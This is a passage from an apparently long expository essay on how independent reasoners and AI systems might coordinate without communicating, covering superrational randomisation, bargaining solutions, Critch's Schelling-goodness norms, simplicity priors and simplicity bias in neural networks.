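The disagreement may not last. An agent could test her belief by occasionally cooperating at random, but random defections could also break up a good arrangement. Agents also use general methods, refined on cases they can check, to predict how others will behave. If a few such methods are much better than the rest, capable reasoners may come to share them and agree about untested cases too. It is an open question whether such a small set of methods exists.

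### When the players need to act differently

Superrational players can agree to randomise. If both players in the two-person prisoner's dilemma cooperate with probability $p$, each expects to earn $1 + 3p - p^2$ dollars. This is highest when $p$ is 1, so randomising gains them nothing. But if a lone defector earned $10 instead of $5, the expected payoff would be $1 + 8p - 6p^2$, and the best shared policy would be to cooperate with probability 2/3. Each player would then expect about $3.67, compared with $3 if both always cooperated.

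In Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, someone can win only if the players don't all act the same way. A trillionaire writes to 20 leading rational thinkers, who may not contact one another. If exactly one of them replies, that person wins a billion dollars. Otherwise, nobody wins anything.

The players all face the same situation, and neither "reply" nor "don't reply" works if everyone does it. They need a shared probability $p$ of replying. The chance that exactly one person replies is

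$$20\,p\,(1-p)^{19},$$

which is highest when $p = 1/20$. Each player should therefore roll a 20-sided die and reply only if it shows a particular face. The chance of success is then $(19/20)^{19}$, or about 38%. About 36% of the time nobody replies, and about 26% of the time two or more people do.

All 20 players have found the best policy they can share, yet they still usually fail. Neither more intelligence nor greater similarity would raise their 38% chance of winning. Exact copies with no source of randomness would all reply or all stay silent, so they would never win. A player whose die comes up wrong may be tempted to reply anyway, since she has nothing to lose, but Hofstadter insists that if she would ignore the result, she never really decided to roll the die.

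He then gave his readers a similar problem with real money. The prize in his Luring Lottery was $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries, and anyone could claim any number of entries on a single postcard. Hofstadter estimated that about 10,000 people had carefully read the column, which also explained the solution to the Platonia dilemma. In that case, each should have sent one entry with a probability of about 1 in 6,667. More than 2,000 people wrote in. Of these, 1,133 claimed one entry each, while others claimed so many that the prize was effectively zero. Only a few people who reasoned differently were needed to ruin the result for the readers who followed the argument. It is impossible to tell from the postcards how many readers did follow it, because nearly all of them would have sent nothing.

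Labels can let players act differently on purpose. Oesterheld considers a version of the Platonia dilemma in which exactly five of the 20 players must reply. The best shared policy is to reply with probability 1/4, which succeeds about 20% of the time. Suppose each letter has a different number from 1 to 20 on the back. If the players all settle on the same five numbers before turning their letters over, and only the players with those numbers reply, they are certain to succeed.

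Any of the 15,504 sets of five numbers would work. The players no longer have the problem of acting differently, but they have to choose the same rule without conferring. This is a pure coordination game, like the number problem. Oesterheld suggests they look for a set that stands out, such as 1 to 5. He thinks correlation between the players would help but would not be decisive.

### When several shared answers tie

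In step 4 of his argument, Hofstadter asks which outcome is best if everyone acts alike. In the number problem, a hundred outcomes tie for best, so the argument already fails at step 1. Oesterheld remarks in passing that C and D are unlikely to be exactly equally rational, but the hundred numbers are exactly equally rational, at least in terms of payoffs.

Superrationality would help Gauthier's two friends a little. If they reason alike, neither would have to worry about being the only one to adopt Gauthier's description of their problem. But they would do just as well if they both adopted the description that favours Marylebone, and superrationality gives them no reason to prefer either description.

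An exact copy of you would match your answer even in the number problem, if it were in exactly the same situation and neither of you used a random process. You could say 37 on a whim and be sure that it would say 37 too. Correlated reasoning can thus lead two agents to the same choice, but some other factor has to determine what that choice is, and both agents have to share that factor.

Oesterheld points out that if you act for a particular reason, your action is no evidence of what agents without that reason will do. This matters for reasoners who are alike only in being rational. Two independently built systems might conclude from the same sound argument that they should name the same number. If one then picks the first number on its list and the other picks the number it has encountered most often, their shared argument gives neither any evidence about which number the other will name.

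## Convergence among agents with different goals

Agents with different goals care about which solution they settle on as well as whether they match. In Crawford and colleagues' experiment, a ten-cent difference in prizes was enough to make people fail to coordinate. The difference in stakes could be far larger for AI systems working for rival companies or governments.

Capable reasoners facing a mixed-motive problem cannot simply pick the fair agreement, because there are several reasonable definitions of fairness, and each favours some party over others.

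### Four ways to divide the same gains

Suppose Xenia and Yusuf can cooperate on a project. If they don't agree on terms, each gets a payoff of 0. If they do, Xenia gets $x$ and Yusuf gets $y$, which can be any non-negative payoffs that satisfy

$$y \le 10, \qquad x + 2y \le 24.$$

An agreement is *Pareto-optimal* if no other agreement would make one player better off without making the other worse off. Here, the Pareto-optimal agreements are those with $x + 2y = 24$, and moving from one to another costs Xenia two units for every unit that Yusuf gains. Four well-known rules each pick out one of them:

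| Rule | What it does | Xenia | Yusuf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining solution | Maximises the product of the players' gains | 12 | 6 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | Gives both players the same fraction of the most they could get | 13.1 | 5.5 |
| Equal payoffs | Gives both players the same amount | 8 | 8 |
| Largest sum | Maximises the total | 24 | 0 |

For the Nash solution, replacing $x$ with $24 - 2y$ turns the product into $y(24 - 2y)$, which is largest when $y$ is 6. For the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, Xenia could get at most 24 and Yusuf at most 10, and each gets about 55% of their maximum. Xenia does best under the largest sum, followed by Kalai–Smorodinsky, Nash and equal payoffs. Yusuf ranks the four rules in the opposite order.

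Now suppose that the two must submit their demands separately, and that both get nothing if the demands cannot both be met. Xenia uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and demands 13.1, while Yusuf uses the Nash solution and demands 6. Together they need $13.1 + 2 \times 6 = 25.1$, which is more than 24, so both get nothing, even though the two solutions differ by only about one unit for Xenia and half a unit for Yusuf. If they had swapped rules, both demands would have been met, but some of the gains would have gone unclaimed.

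The same thing happens with any two of the four rules. Of the 16 possible pairs of choices, four match, six leave gains unclaimed and six are infeasible. A pair is infeasible when each player chooses whichever of the two rules is better for them.

Players with similar ideas of fairness can guard against incompatible demands by each asking for slightly less than their rule recommends. If Xenia and Yusuf had each asked for 5% less, their demands would have been compatible. If Xenia had used the Nash solution and Yusuf equal payoffs, each would have had to ask for about 14% less, and if Xenia had instead maximized the sum of payoffs, 40% less. But the more confident Xenia is that Yusuf will reduce his demand, the less reason she has to reduce hers.

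Neither player has made a mistake that the other could point out. Theorists usually defend a bargaining rule by listing *axioms* (conditions that any good rule should meet) and proving that only their rule meets them all. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions share most of their axioms. Both pick a Pareto-optimal agreement, and neither depends on the players' names or the units in which anyone measures utility.

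The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions differ on one axiom. The Nash solution satisfies *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which says that removing agreements the players would not have chosen anyway should not change the result. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution replaces this with *individual monotonicity*, which says that if new possibilities raise the most that one player could get and leave the other's maximum unchanged, the first player should not end up with less.

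The two rules respond differently to the cap on Yusuf's payoff. Without it, he could get as much as 12, and both rules would recommend (12, 6). The cap only removes agreements that give him more than 10, so it doesn't change the Nash solution. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, lowering the most he could get reduces his payoff by about half a unit. Someone could reasonably think that Yusuf's claim is weaker because his best possible payoff is lower, or that agreements nobody would have chosen are irrelevant.

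Another problem with the equal-payoff and largest-sum rules is that they require a common scale for the two players' utilities. Utility numbers normally represent only one person's preferences, so tripling all of Yusuf's numbers doesn't change what he wants. But it would move the equal-payoff agreement from (8, 8) to (14.4, 4.8) on the original scale, and the largest-sum agreement from (24, 0) to (4, 10). The players would have to agree on a scale before using either rule, and each scale favours one of them.

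### A compromise without negotiation

Evidential cooperation in large worlds is an extreme case of the same problem, because the distant agents must settle on a compromise without negotiating. In his bargaining model, Treutlein assumes that each agent's action contributes separately to everyone's utility and that the set of payoffs each agent can produce has a smooth boundary. He then proves that the compromise is Pareto-optimal only if all the agents maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities.

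In one of his examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice's utility is the total that the two of them spend on her goals. Bob's goals have diminishing returns, and an agent who spends $s$ on them produces $\sqrt{2s}$ units of utility for him. If each spends only on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. Under the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, so Alice gets 11.3 and Bob gets 3.85. In effect, both value a unit of Bob's utility at 1.92 units of Alice's.

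If Alice instead counts the two utilities equally, she spends only 0.5 on Bob's goals, while he still spends 1.85 on them. Bob gets about 2.92, which is less than he would have without a deal. The outcome is also wasteful, since dividing the same spending evenly between them would give Bob 3.07 without leaving Alice worse off.

The theorem requires the agents to share a set of weights, but it doesn't specify which set. Every Pareto-optimal compromise maximises some weighted sum of the agents' utilities, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing who gets what. Oesterheld suggested rescaling everyone's utility function to have the same variance and then adding them up. Treutlein gives a two-player example in which this rule makes one player give up 1 so that the other gains 3, with nothing in return. He argues that a rational agent would refuse to take part, so it is better to choose the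 division directly.

He proposes the Nash solution as a possible focal point. Several sets of plausible axioms lead to it, and so does a standard model in which negotiators take turns making offers, as the risk of talks breaking down between offers shrinks to zero. He also found more than ten times as many papers on it as on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. He admits this may be partly because Nash was more famous and published first, but he still expects other civilisations to discover something as simple as maximising a product early.

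The formula's simplicity is a better argument for convergence than the number of papers about it, which is evidence only about human economists. The argument from simplicity could also apply to reasoners with no connection to those economists, provided that they find the same things simple.

Even agents who all adopt the Nash solution need to agree on what would happen without a deal, because the solution measures each player's gains from that point. Suppose Xenia believes she could get 4 on her own, so she maximises $(x - 4)y$ and demands 14. Yusuf still thinks she would get nothing, so he demands 6. Together they need 26, and the deal collapses even though both used the same formula. Treutlein leaves open whether the no-deal outcome should be the one where all agents pursue their own goals or the one where they choose their fallback actions to strengthen their bargaining positions.

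Agents might also cooperate with only some of the others. In one of Treutlein's examples, the Nash solution gives three players 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67, but the first two could guarantee themselves 5 each by leaving out the third, who contributes little. Agents who can't communicate would then have to converge on which coalition to form as well as how to divide the gains. Treutlein also leaves open how much agents would lose by picking different solutions, and whether anyone can rigorously justify the inference "if I choose the Nash solution, others probably will too".

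### Why more intelligence may not settle it

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that these failures could persist even between superintelligent agents. If Xenia and Yusuf foresaw the clash between their rules, they could try to agree on one rule first. But the choice of rule has the same winners and losers as the choice of division, so they would be bargaining over the same thing again, a situation the article describes as "incompatibility problems all the way down". Splitting the difference between their demands is another such rule, and it rewards whoever starts with the more extreme demand.

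An agent that accepts any offer is easy to exploit, so an agent may do better overall by committing itself to reject offers it considers unfair. This could justify Yusuf's refusal of a poor offer, even though it leaves him with nothing. AI systems could acquire such commitments without anyone intending it, for example by imitating people who have them or through training that rewards agents for being hard to exploit.

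The article calls a second difficulty the *prior selection problem*. Agents often have to guess at one another's private information, and their priors, the probabilities they start from, may differ. Suppose Xenia threatens to walk away unless she gets 16, which would leave Yusuf with 4. If he insists on 6, he gets it if she is bluffing and gets nothing if she isn't. He should give in only if he thinks the probability that she means it is above 1/3. Xenia may commit to the threat because she expects him to put that probability at 1/2, when he actually puts it at 1/5. He refuses, and they both end up with nothing, although each acted sensibly given their beliefs. The usual solution in game theory assumes that the players know one another's priors, but no rule of rationality singles out one prior for everyone.

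Experiments suggest that people's ideas of an acceptable division depend heavily on upbringing. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites research by Joseph Henrich and colleagues in which average offers usually ranged from 42% to 48% among Western university students, but from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. Most studies have found less cooperation in games between people from different cultures than in games between people from the same culture, although distrust of strangers could also explain this.

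In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Julian Stastny and colleagues found that simple learning agents often failed to cooperate when they had learned different norms for dividing the gains, even when trained with methods designed to produce cooperation. Agents that could switch between norms cooperated more, but an agent willing to adopt its partner's norm is also easier to exploit.

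The best hope is probably that advanced agents will care more about reaching an agreement than about which reasonable rule they use. Xenia and Yusuf would each lose very little by accepting the other's rule in the dispute between Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky. According to the article, many agents might reason this way, but there is no guarantee that their development will favour it. An agent can be extremely intelligent and still stubborn, and if two flexible agents both give way, they will leave some of the gains unclaimed.

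More knowledge can even make agreement harder. Suppose the two players had to choose a rule before learning who would be in Xenia's position and who in Yusuf's. With an equal chance of each, both would expect 12 from the largest sum, 9.3 from Kalai–Smorodinsky, 9 from Nash and 8 from equal payoffs. Both would therefore prefer the largest sum, and the best choice would be clear, as in Hi-Lo. They would lose this common interest once they learned their positions. The article argues that, for similar reasons, today's AI developers, who can't tell which arrangement would favour them, are in a better position to agree than their more far-sighted successors will be.

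### Norms for very different civilisations

Agents who can't agree on how to divide gains might still agree on some basic rules of conduct. The AI researcher Andrew Critch makes an ambitious case for this in *Acausal normalcy* (2023), which begins with acausal trade. In such a trade, agents who have no contact each do something for the other because they can work out that the other will do the same. In the usual story, two civilisations simulate each other and strike a deal in which one makes some paperclips, which the other values, and the other looks after some animals in return.

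Critch thinks it would be much easier for a civilisation to reason about what civilisations in general would find agreeable. This would produce general norms more than individual trades. He expects many of these norms to concern boundaries, such as cell membranes, garden fences, firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. "Get my consent before entering my home" is a better candidate for a universal norm than "copy this season's fashions", because agents need boundaries to exist and function. By the same norm, aliens should get our consent before they visit Earth.

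When a reader asked why civilisations wouldn't merge their goals into a single utility function instead, Critch replied that they would first have to decide how. They could multiply utilities, as Nash does, or add them, and they would need protection against civilisations that had exaggerated their preferences. Critch concludes that norms about boundaries are more fundamental. His reply also shows that he isn't relying on all civilisations to share a bargaining solution.

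*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (Critch, 2026) defines a population's *Schelling answer* to a question with a fixed list of answers. It is the answer that would be most common if each agent answered separately, all of them were trying to give the population's most common answer, and this was common knowledge. The *cosmic Schelling answer* is the Schelling answer for a population drawn from every plausible kind of intelligent civilisation. A behaviour is cosmically Schelling-good if the cosmic Schelling answer to "Is it good or bad?" is "good".

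This is a claim about what agents would say in a hypothetical game, and Critch stresses that it is different from claiming that the behaviour is good. The agents may want very different things outside the game, but within it they all want their answers to match. Critch has in effect replaced a mixed-motive problem with a pure coordination game about what to call good.

His main example is stealing, which he defines roughly as taking resources across an agent's boundary without permission, in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. His argument runs as follows:

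1. Any group that makes plans and stores resources needs some stable expectations about who controls them, so it is easy to see why a civilisation would oppose stealing.
2. It is hard to imagine a civilisation that thrives while openly endorsing stealing, because each part would have to spend so much on guarding against the others.
3. This asymmetry is easy to notice, and agents can expect one another to notice it.
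4. Agents who are trying to give the most common answer will therefore say "bad".

By a parallel argument, mutually beneficial trade is cosmically Schelling-good. In both cases, "good" and "bad" mean only that the behaviour counts for or against an action that involves it, other things being equal. Critch also gives weight to norms that work at every scale (between people, groups and civilisations), because they help populations grow and so tend to have more agents supporting them.

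He thinks large populations make the game easier. If you had to meet someone in Paris without having arranged a place, you might guess the Eiffel Tower, and you would probably be more confident if ten other people, chosen at random from all living humans, were trying to join you. The most common choice is more predictable in a larger sample, which encourages more people to act on their guess. But the effect depends on knowing what the population is like. One Parisian reader, for example, first thought of the square in front of Notre-Dame. Adding more people doesn't help if you have no idea where they like to meet.

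The game is also easy because it has only two answers. Agents who answered at random would match half the time, and a small shared leaning towards one answer could be enough to make them all choose it. Xenia and Yusuf, by contrast, have a line of possible agreements to choose from. The norm in favour of mutually beneficial trade rules out the largest sum, which gives Yusuf nothing, but it doesn't help them choose among the other three rules. They could also both condemn stealing and still disagree about whether Xenia was already entitled to 4. That disagreement led to their incompatible demands of 14 and 6.

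Critch qualifies his claims by noting that agents can recognise a norm without following it. He has known communities in which "bad" was clearly the Schelling answer to a question about premarital sex, although most people were having it. He also doesn't expect easy agreement about exceptions, such as killing in self-defence, and he is less confident about questions that depend on one species' biology and history, such as whether to punish homosexuality.

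A complicated argument could also overturn a simple one. Suppose 10% of the population would call something good for a simple reason, 20% would call it bad for a simple reason, and 70% would call it good for a reason that is hard to understand. An agent that could follow only the simple reasons would guess "bad", while one that understood all three might guess "good". Differences in ability could therefore keep agents from guessing the same answer even if each reasoned well.

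Critch thinks almost any agent with goals has some reason to follow the norms, because agents that respect simple, widely recognised norms will find more partners. But he does not offer the norms as a solution to AI safety. In the 2023 essay he strongly suspects that they are not compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey them automatically, and in the 2026 essay he warns that intelligent beings can defect from moral principles if they are free enough and don't care enough about morality.

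That reason is weakest for the agents we would most like to restrain. A reviewer of the 2023 essay pointed out that some agents have little to fear from others, and that the agents whose opinions matter may not consider humans their peers. The reviewer also doubted that human moral philosophy is a good guide to what distant civilisations accept, since most of them might, for example, hate logarithmic spirals for some reason we know nothing about.

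### Whether others would ask the same question

Several readers of the 2026 essay argued that the answer depends on how the question is worded. A civilisation that raids its neighbours might agree that "bad" is the best guess for "stealing", yet find it odd to use one word for stealing from insiders and from outsiders. If it asked about these separately, it might expect "bad" for insiders and "good" for outsiders. Critch replied that stealing between groups is still stealing, but at the next scale up, where the groups are members of a larger system that can flourish through trade or perish through conflict. He conceded that if the question were whether it is better to steal from insiders or outsiders, the answer might be outsiders.

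The answer also depends on who belongs to the population. One reader thought Critch had given too little weight to civilisations in which a single agent has taken over its planet. To reduce this dependence, Critch suggests starting with one's own idea of a cosmically general population, finding out what its members would regard as a cosmically general population, averaging their answers, and repeating. He thinks it more likely than not that "stealing is bad" would survive each round, but labels this speculation.

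The most damaging objection is that other agents may never ask about stealing. A commenter who writes software with AI agents described routinely shutting down agents that had gone off course and reclaiming their resources. In a civilisation where every agent serves one superintelligence, this might be normal. Its members might consider stealing good, because asking permission wastes resources, or might never think of it as a moral issue. Stealing may seem an obvious test case to us only because humans have conflicting goals and can't easily create loyal helpers.

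Critch answered that he chose stealing because of his work on a mathematical account of what separates an agent from its environment, not because stealing matters to humans. He had noticed that agents which persist tend to have their boundaries respected, and had then looked for an English word for taking things across a boundary. He also denied assuming that real agents are trying to answer the same question. His claim is about what agents would answer if they were playing the hypothetical game, in which they share that question.

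This reply protects the definition, but it makes the result less useful for coordination by default. Critch's argument could help real agents converge on an answer only after they had converged on a question. Agents who have never communicated have no common knowledge that they are playing Critch's game, or that its question is about stealing rather than some other category of behaviour. Gauthier's two friends had the same difficulty, since each had a reason to redescribe their choice of station only if the other would.

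## Whether simplicity makes some answers canonical

Treutlein expected distant civilisations to discover the Nash solution early because maximising a product is simple. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had made a broader argument from simplicity in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985). He thought we could converse with intelligent aliens if they wanted to cooperate, because every evolving mind eventually comes across the same few simple ideas.

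His argument relies on what he called the sparseness principle: if simple processes produce two similar things, the two will usually be identical. There are few small sets of rules, yet each can have an enormous number of consequences. If you change those consequences slightly, probably no equally small set of rules would produce the altered version. A search that starts with simple ideas will therefore find the original long before it finds anything that merely resembles it.

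Arithmetic is his main example. If you leave out the number 4 and say that 2 + 2 is 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once you have repaired everything else, you have only renamed the old numbers. If you instead treat 139 and 145 as the same number, 6 becomes 0 and 4 + 5 becomes 3, which makes the numbers useless for counting things.

Minsky also described an experiment in which he and his student Daniel Bobrow worked through the smallest Turing machines, abstract computers that read and write symbols according to a finite table of rules. Among the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all lengthened a string of symbols by one, over and over. Minsky saw this as the beginning of counting. He concluded that machines that count in a similar but different way must be so much more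 complicated that no mind is likely to find one before finding many of the ordinary kind.

A few thousand machines in one notation are a small sample, and Minsky admitted that his arguments were very weak. But the experiment suggests that minds could converge without trying to if they search in roughly the same order, from simple to complicated, and stop at the first thing that works. He thought this was why people can trust one another's words. Two people could in principle apply "green" to the same objects and mean different things by it, but one of the meanings would probably be far more complicated, so both will have learned the simpler one.

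This argument is weaker for the number problem, because all hundred answers belong to the same arithmetic. Two reasoners can agree about every sum, yet one may answer 7 and the other 50. Minsky expected sparseness to fail at some point, because complicated things can vary in many ways. He also warned that introspection is a poor guide to which ideas are simple. Standing on two feet, for example, feels easy but takes very complex machinery in the brain.

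### Finding an idea and singling it out

The prime numbers are a popular candidate for a signal that any intelligent species would recognise. Stephen Wolfram argues in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that they would make a poor one, because a vast range of systems with no apparent intelligence can carry out the simple computations that generate primes. He also doubts that every advanced intelligence would care about them. He says that very little human technology depends on primes, and that their popularity among mathematicians is weak evidence because human mathematics covers only a tiny fraction of possible mathematics.

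The remark about technology is debatable, since RSA encryption depends on multiplying large primes, but the doubt doesn't depend on that remark. Wolfram and Minsky both think that simple computations occur almost everywhere, so an alien mathematician may well know what a prime is. But to use the primes as a focal point, she would also have to rank them above the squares, the powers of two and whatever else her own mathematics contains, and expect us to do the same. Being easy to find may even make an idea a worse focal point. Wolfram observes that features common to many systems, such as repetition and nesting, inevitably appear throughout nature as well, so they don't stand out.

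### Measuring simplicity in bits

Computer scientists have a precise measure of simplicity. It starts from a universal machine $U$, a computer that can imitate any other if someone supplies the right program. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program $p$ that makes $U$ print $x$:

$$K_U(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}.$$

A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short program prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

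The *simplicity prior* gives each answer the weight $2^{-K_U(x)}$, so each extra bit of description halves the weight. An answer with a 5-bit description gets eight times the weight of one with an 8-bit description. A prior describes what to expect, but players could turn it into a rule for choosing by always naming the answer with the greatest weight. They would have to approximate the weights, because no algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity exactly. If everyone arrived at the same weights, this rule would be a strong candidate for a canonical convention.

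The trouble is that the weights depend on $U$, which serves as the language of description. The *invariance theorem* limits how much they depend on it. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c$ such that, for every object $x$,

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c.$$

To see why, suppose you have the shortest program for $x$ on $V$. You can run it on $U$ by first giving $U$ an interpreter, a program that makes it imitate $V$. This adds the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every $x$. You can run programs for $U$ on $V$ in the same way.

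If $c$ is 1,000 bits, and two theories of a large body of data take one million and two million bits to describe, users of both machines will agree about which theory is simpler. But the answers to the number problem differ by only a few bits. Seven bits are enough to pick any number from 1 to 100 out of a list, so a player may find that 100 takes 4 bits and 64 takes 7. Even a constant of 2 bits, which is much less than the usual length of an interpreter, would allow another player's machine to reverse the order, with 6 bits for 100 and 5 for 64.

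Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that if two people fix their machines in advance and examine a longer and longer sequence, their measures of its complexity per symbol will converge. But for a given sequence, the difference between its complexities on two machines can be any size, depending on which machines you choose.

Number bases show the problem on a small scale. Here are four possible answers as three players would write them:

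| Number | In base ten | In base two | In base three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sixty-four | 64 | 1000000 | 2101 |
| Eighty-one | 81 | 1010001 | 10000 |
| One hundred | 100 | 1100100 | 10201 |

Suppose three players write numbers in different bases, and each chooses the largest number up to 100 that they write as a 1 followed only by zeros. That number is a power of their base, so they choose 100, 64 and 81, and no two match. This can happen even if all three are excellent mathematicians who can convert between bases instantly. The bases work like the frames in Bacharach's theory, because they determine which options each player can single out easily.

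The best argument for convergence in the same table is that the number 1 looks simple in all three bases, and counting starts with it in any notation. A player who doesn't know which base the others use would do well to look for an answer that is simple in many languages, and a more capable reasoner could probably check more of them. This may be why 1 replaced 7 as the favourite number in Mehta, Starmer and Sugden's experiment when people were trying to match each other's answers.

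But the players have to look for the simplest number, not the roundest, and the list has to contain one that is simple in every language. If the range were 30 to 100, 1 would not be available, and the largest powers would still be 64, 81 and 100. The players might also notice that the range ends at 100, which suggests that whoever set it counts in tens, so the base-two player could reasonably switch to 100. She would then be relying on a clue about a particular person's habits, which has little to do with simplicity.

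### The search for a neutral language

Some description languages are obviously perverse, so perhaps reasoners could rule those out and converge on a natural one. Markus Müller gives an extreme example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010). If a coin is tossed a million times, the resulting string $s$ will have a weight of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ on an ordinary universal machine. A second machine could be built that prints $s$ if its input is 0 and, if its input starts with 1, runs the rest on the ordinary machine. The second machine is still universal, but it gives $s$ a weight of at least one half.

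Müller tried to define how natural a machine is by how easily other machines can imitate it. The odd machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single bit, whereas the ordinary one needs the million-bit string to imitate the odd one. He therefore imagined feeding random bits to a universal machine and tracking which machine it imitates after each bit. If this walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine is. Averaging over all the machines would then give a measure of complexity that did not depend on choosing one of them.

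The walk never settles into a stable distribution. Müller constructs an endless chain of universal machines, in which the probability of moving to the next machine rises at each step, and proves that the walk has at least a 28% chance of following the chain forever. The walk does settle on some smaller sets of machines, but someone has to choose which set to use.

Renaming is a more basic obstacle. Swapping every 0 and 1 in a machine's output gives another machine, on which 01000 is as simple as 10111 was on the original. Müller proves that if a set of machines on which the walk settles down includes the swapped version of each of its members, the two strings must be equally probable. This removes an arbitrary preference for one string over the other, but two players who must choose the same string need such a preference. The same applies to the robots that can both swerve left or both swerve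 right, because swapping the names of the directions changes nothing else.

The set of all universal machines allows so many renamings that every string would have to be as probable as infinitely many others. That is impossible, because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Müller concludes that every attempt to eliminate the dependence on the machine must fail, though he doesn't prove this for every conceivable method. One possible objection is that some renamings are much more complicated than others, but measuring how complicated a renaming is requires a language. Even a simple renaming, such as exchanging 0 and 1, can change the choice between options whose descriptions differ in length by only a bit or two.

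Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of machine can matter even more for an agent that has to act. Their example is AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to simpler ones, updates the weights on its evidence and takes the action with the highest expected reward. If AIXI only had to predict a computable sequence, changing the machine would change the bound on its errors by at most a constant, but there is no such guarantee for its actions.

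For any computable policy, such as always driving on the left, Leike and Hutter construct a prior that gives a high weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never rewards it again if it deviates. Following the policy produces no evidence against this environment, so the agent never discovers that the punishment is imaginary. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the prior's threshold is 0.01, the agent remains about 99% confident in the punishing environment and values any deviation at less than 0.01. It will therefore stick to the policy as long as it expects the policy to yield more than 0.01. Another agent with a different prior could keep to the right for the same reason, and neither would have made a mistake in reasoning.

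Leike and Hutter consider ruling out such priors by requiring that the agent's machine and some reference machine can imitate each other with short programs, but object that this only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. The requirement is also less strict than it sounds. With a threshold of 1/1,000, the machine behind the dogmatic prior needs just 10 extra bits to imitate the reference machine. The length of the program the reference machine needs to imitate that machine depends partly on how complicated the policy is, so a dogmatic prior that favours a simple policy needs a comparatively short one.

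*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that agents can reduce the damage from a bad prior by exploring more. This helps an agent whose environment doesn't change while it learns, but players with only one round cannot explore.

Sterkenburg reports that many still see the choice of machine as a main challenge for this approach. He also notes that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to the ideal, given a suitable choice of machine and limits on computation. So even if we knew that two systems both approximate the ideal, we could not infer whether they treat the same things as simple.

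### Shared preferences and shared languages

Nobody builds most of the machines in these proofs, and real neural networks have enough in common that they might measure simplicity in similar ways. Without that similarity, a shared preference for simplicity would not help two systems coordinate.

Suppose two systems must match on X or Y. One finds X one bit simpler than Y, the other finds Y one bit simpler than X, and each chooses with probabilities proportional to its simplicity weights. The first picks X two thirds of the time and the second one third of the time, so they match about 44% of the time. If the differences were three bits, they would match only 20% of the time, and if each always chose the option it found simpler, they would never match. If they shared a language, they would match 56%, 80% and 100% of the time in these three cases. A stronger preference for simplicity therefore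 helps systems match when they share a language, but makes matching less likely when they don't.

There is good evidence that neural networks also favor simple functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied networks that take seven binary inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions from inputs to answers. They set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. Estimating complexity with a standard compression algorithm, they found that a function's probability fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose, much as it does under the simplicity prior. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes similar findings for common network designs.

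Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, which left about $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions that fitted the training data perfectly. The networks' preference for simple functions narrowed this range, but over a thousand random starts for each task, they still converged on many different functions. The strength of the preference also depended on the networks' design. With one common type of unit, it weakened considerably as the initial weights became more spread out, while with another it barely changed.

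Sterkenburg objects to treating this bias as a stand-in for a universal simplicity prior, because the bias matches one type of compression algorithm, and others are possible. Mingard and colleagues report that other complexity measures give similar results, so the popular measures may agree well enough in practice. That would support convergence among the kinds of systems people build now, but it wouldn't show that every capable reasoner uses one of those measures.

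The best evidence that networks also share something like a language comes from Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*. They trained networks on pictures in which several cues predicted the label equally well. For example, every object in one category might be red, square and small. They then tested the networks on pictures that mixed the cues, such as a large red triangle, to see which cue each network had learned to use.

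Scimeca and colleagues tried three quite different network designs, including a Vision Transformer, and ran each experiment from ten random starts. All three designs relied mainly on colour. Without colour as a cue, they relied mainly on scale. On photographs of faces, the networks generally relied most on ethnicity, followed by gender and age. The researchers found that the networks favoured cues with lower estimated Kolmogorov complexity, and that many more settings of a network's weights produce solutions based on those cues.

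This is close to a focal choice, since the networks picked the same one of several equally good solutions without any contact. But they all received pictures as grids of coloured pixels, which makes colour very easy to extract. A system that received only outlines would have had to use another cue. The paper also cites earlier work in which networks trained on photographs relied heavily on texture, while people paid more attention to overall shape. Networks can therefore converge on a simple cue that differs from the one people find simple.

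Even systems with the same design may come to rely on different cues if one has seen more data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a trade-off between the bits needed to describe a rule and the bits needed to encode the errors it leaves. Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and another 0.5 bits per example for its errors, while a shape rule takes 600 bits and 0.1 per example. To minimise the total, a learner should use colour with 1,000 examples (600 bits instead of 700) and shape with 2,000 (800 bits instead of 1,100).

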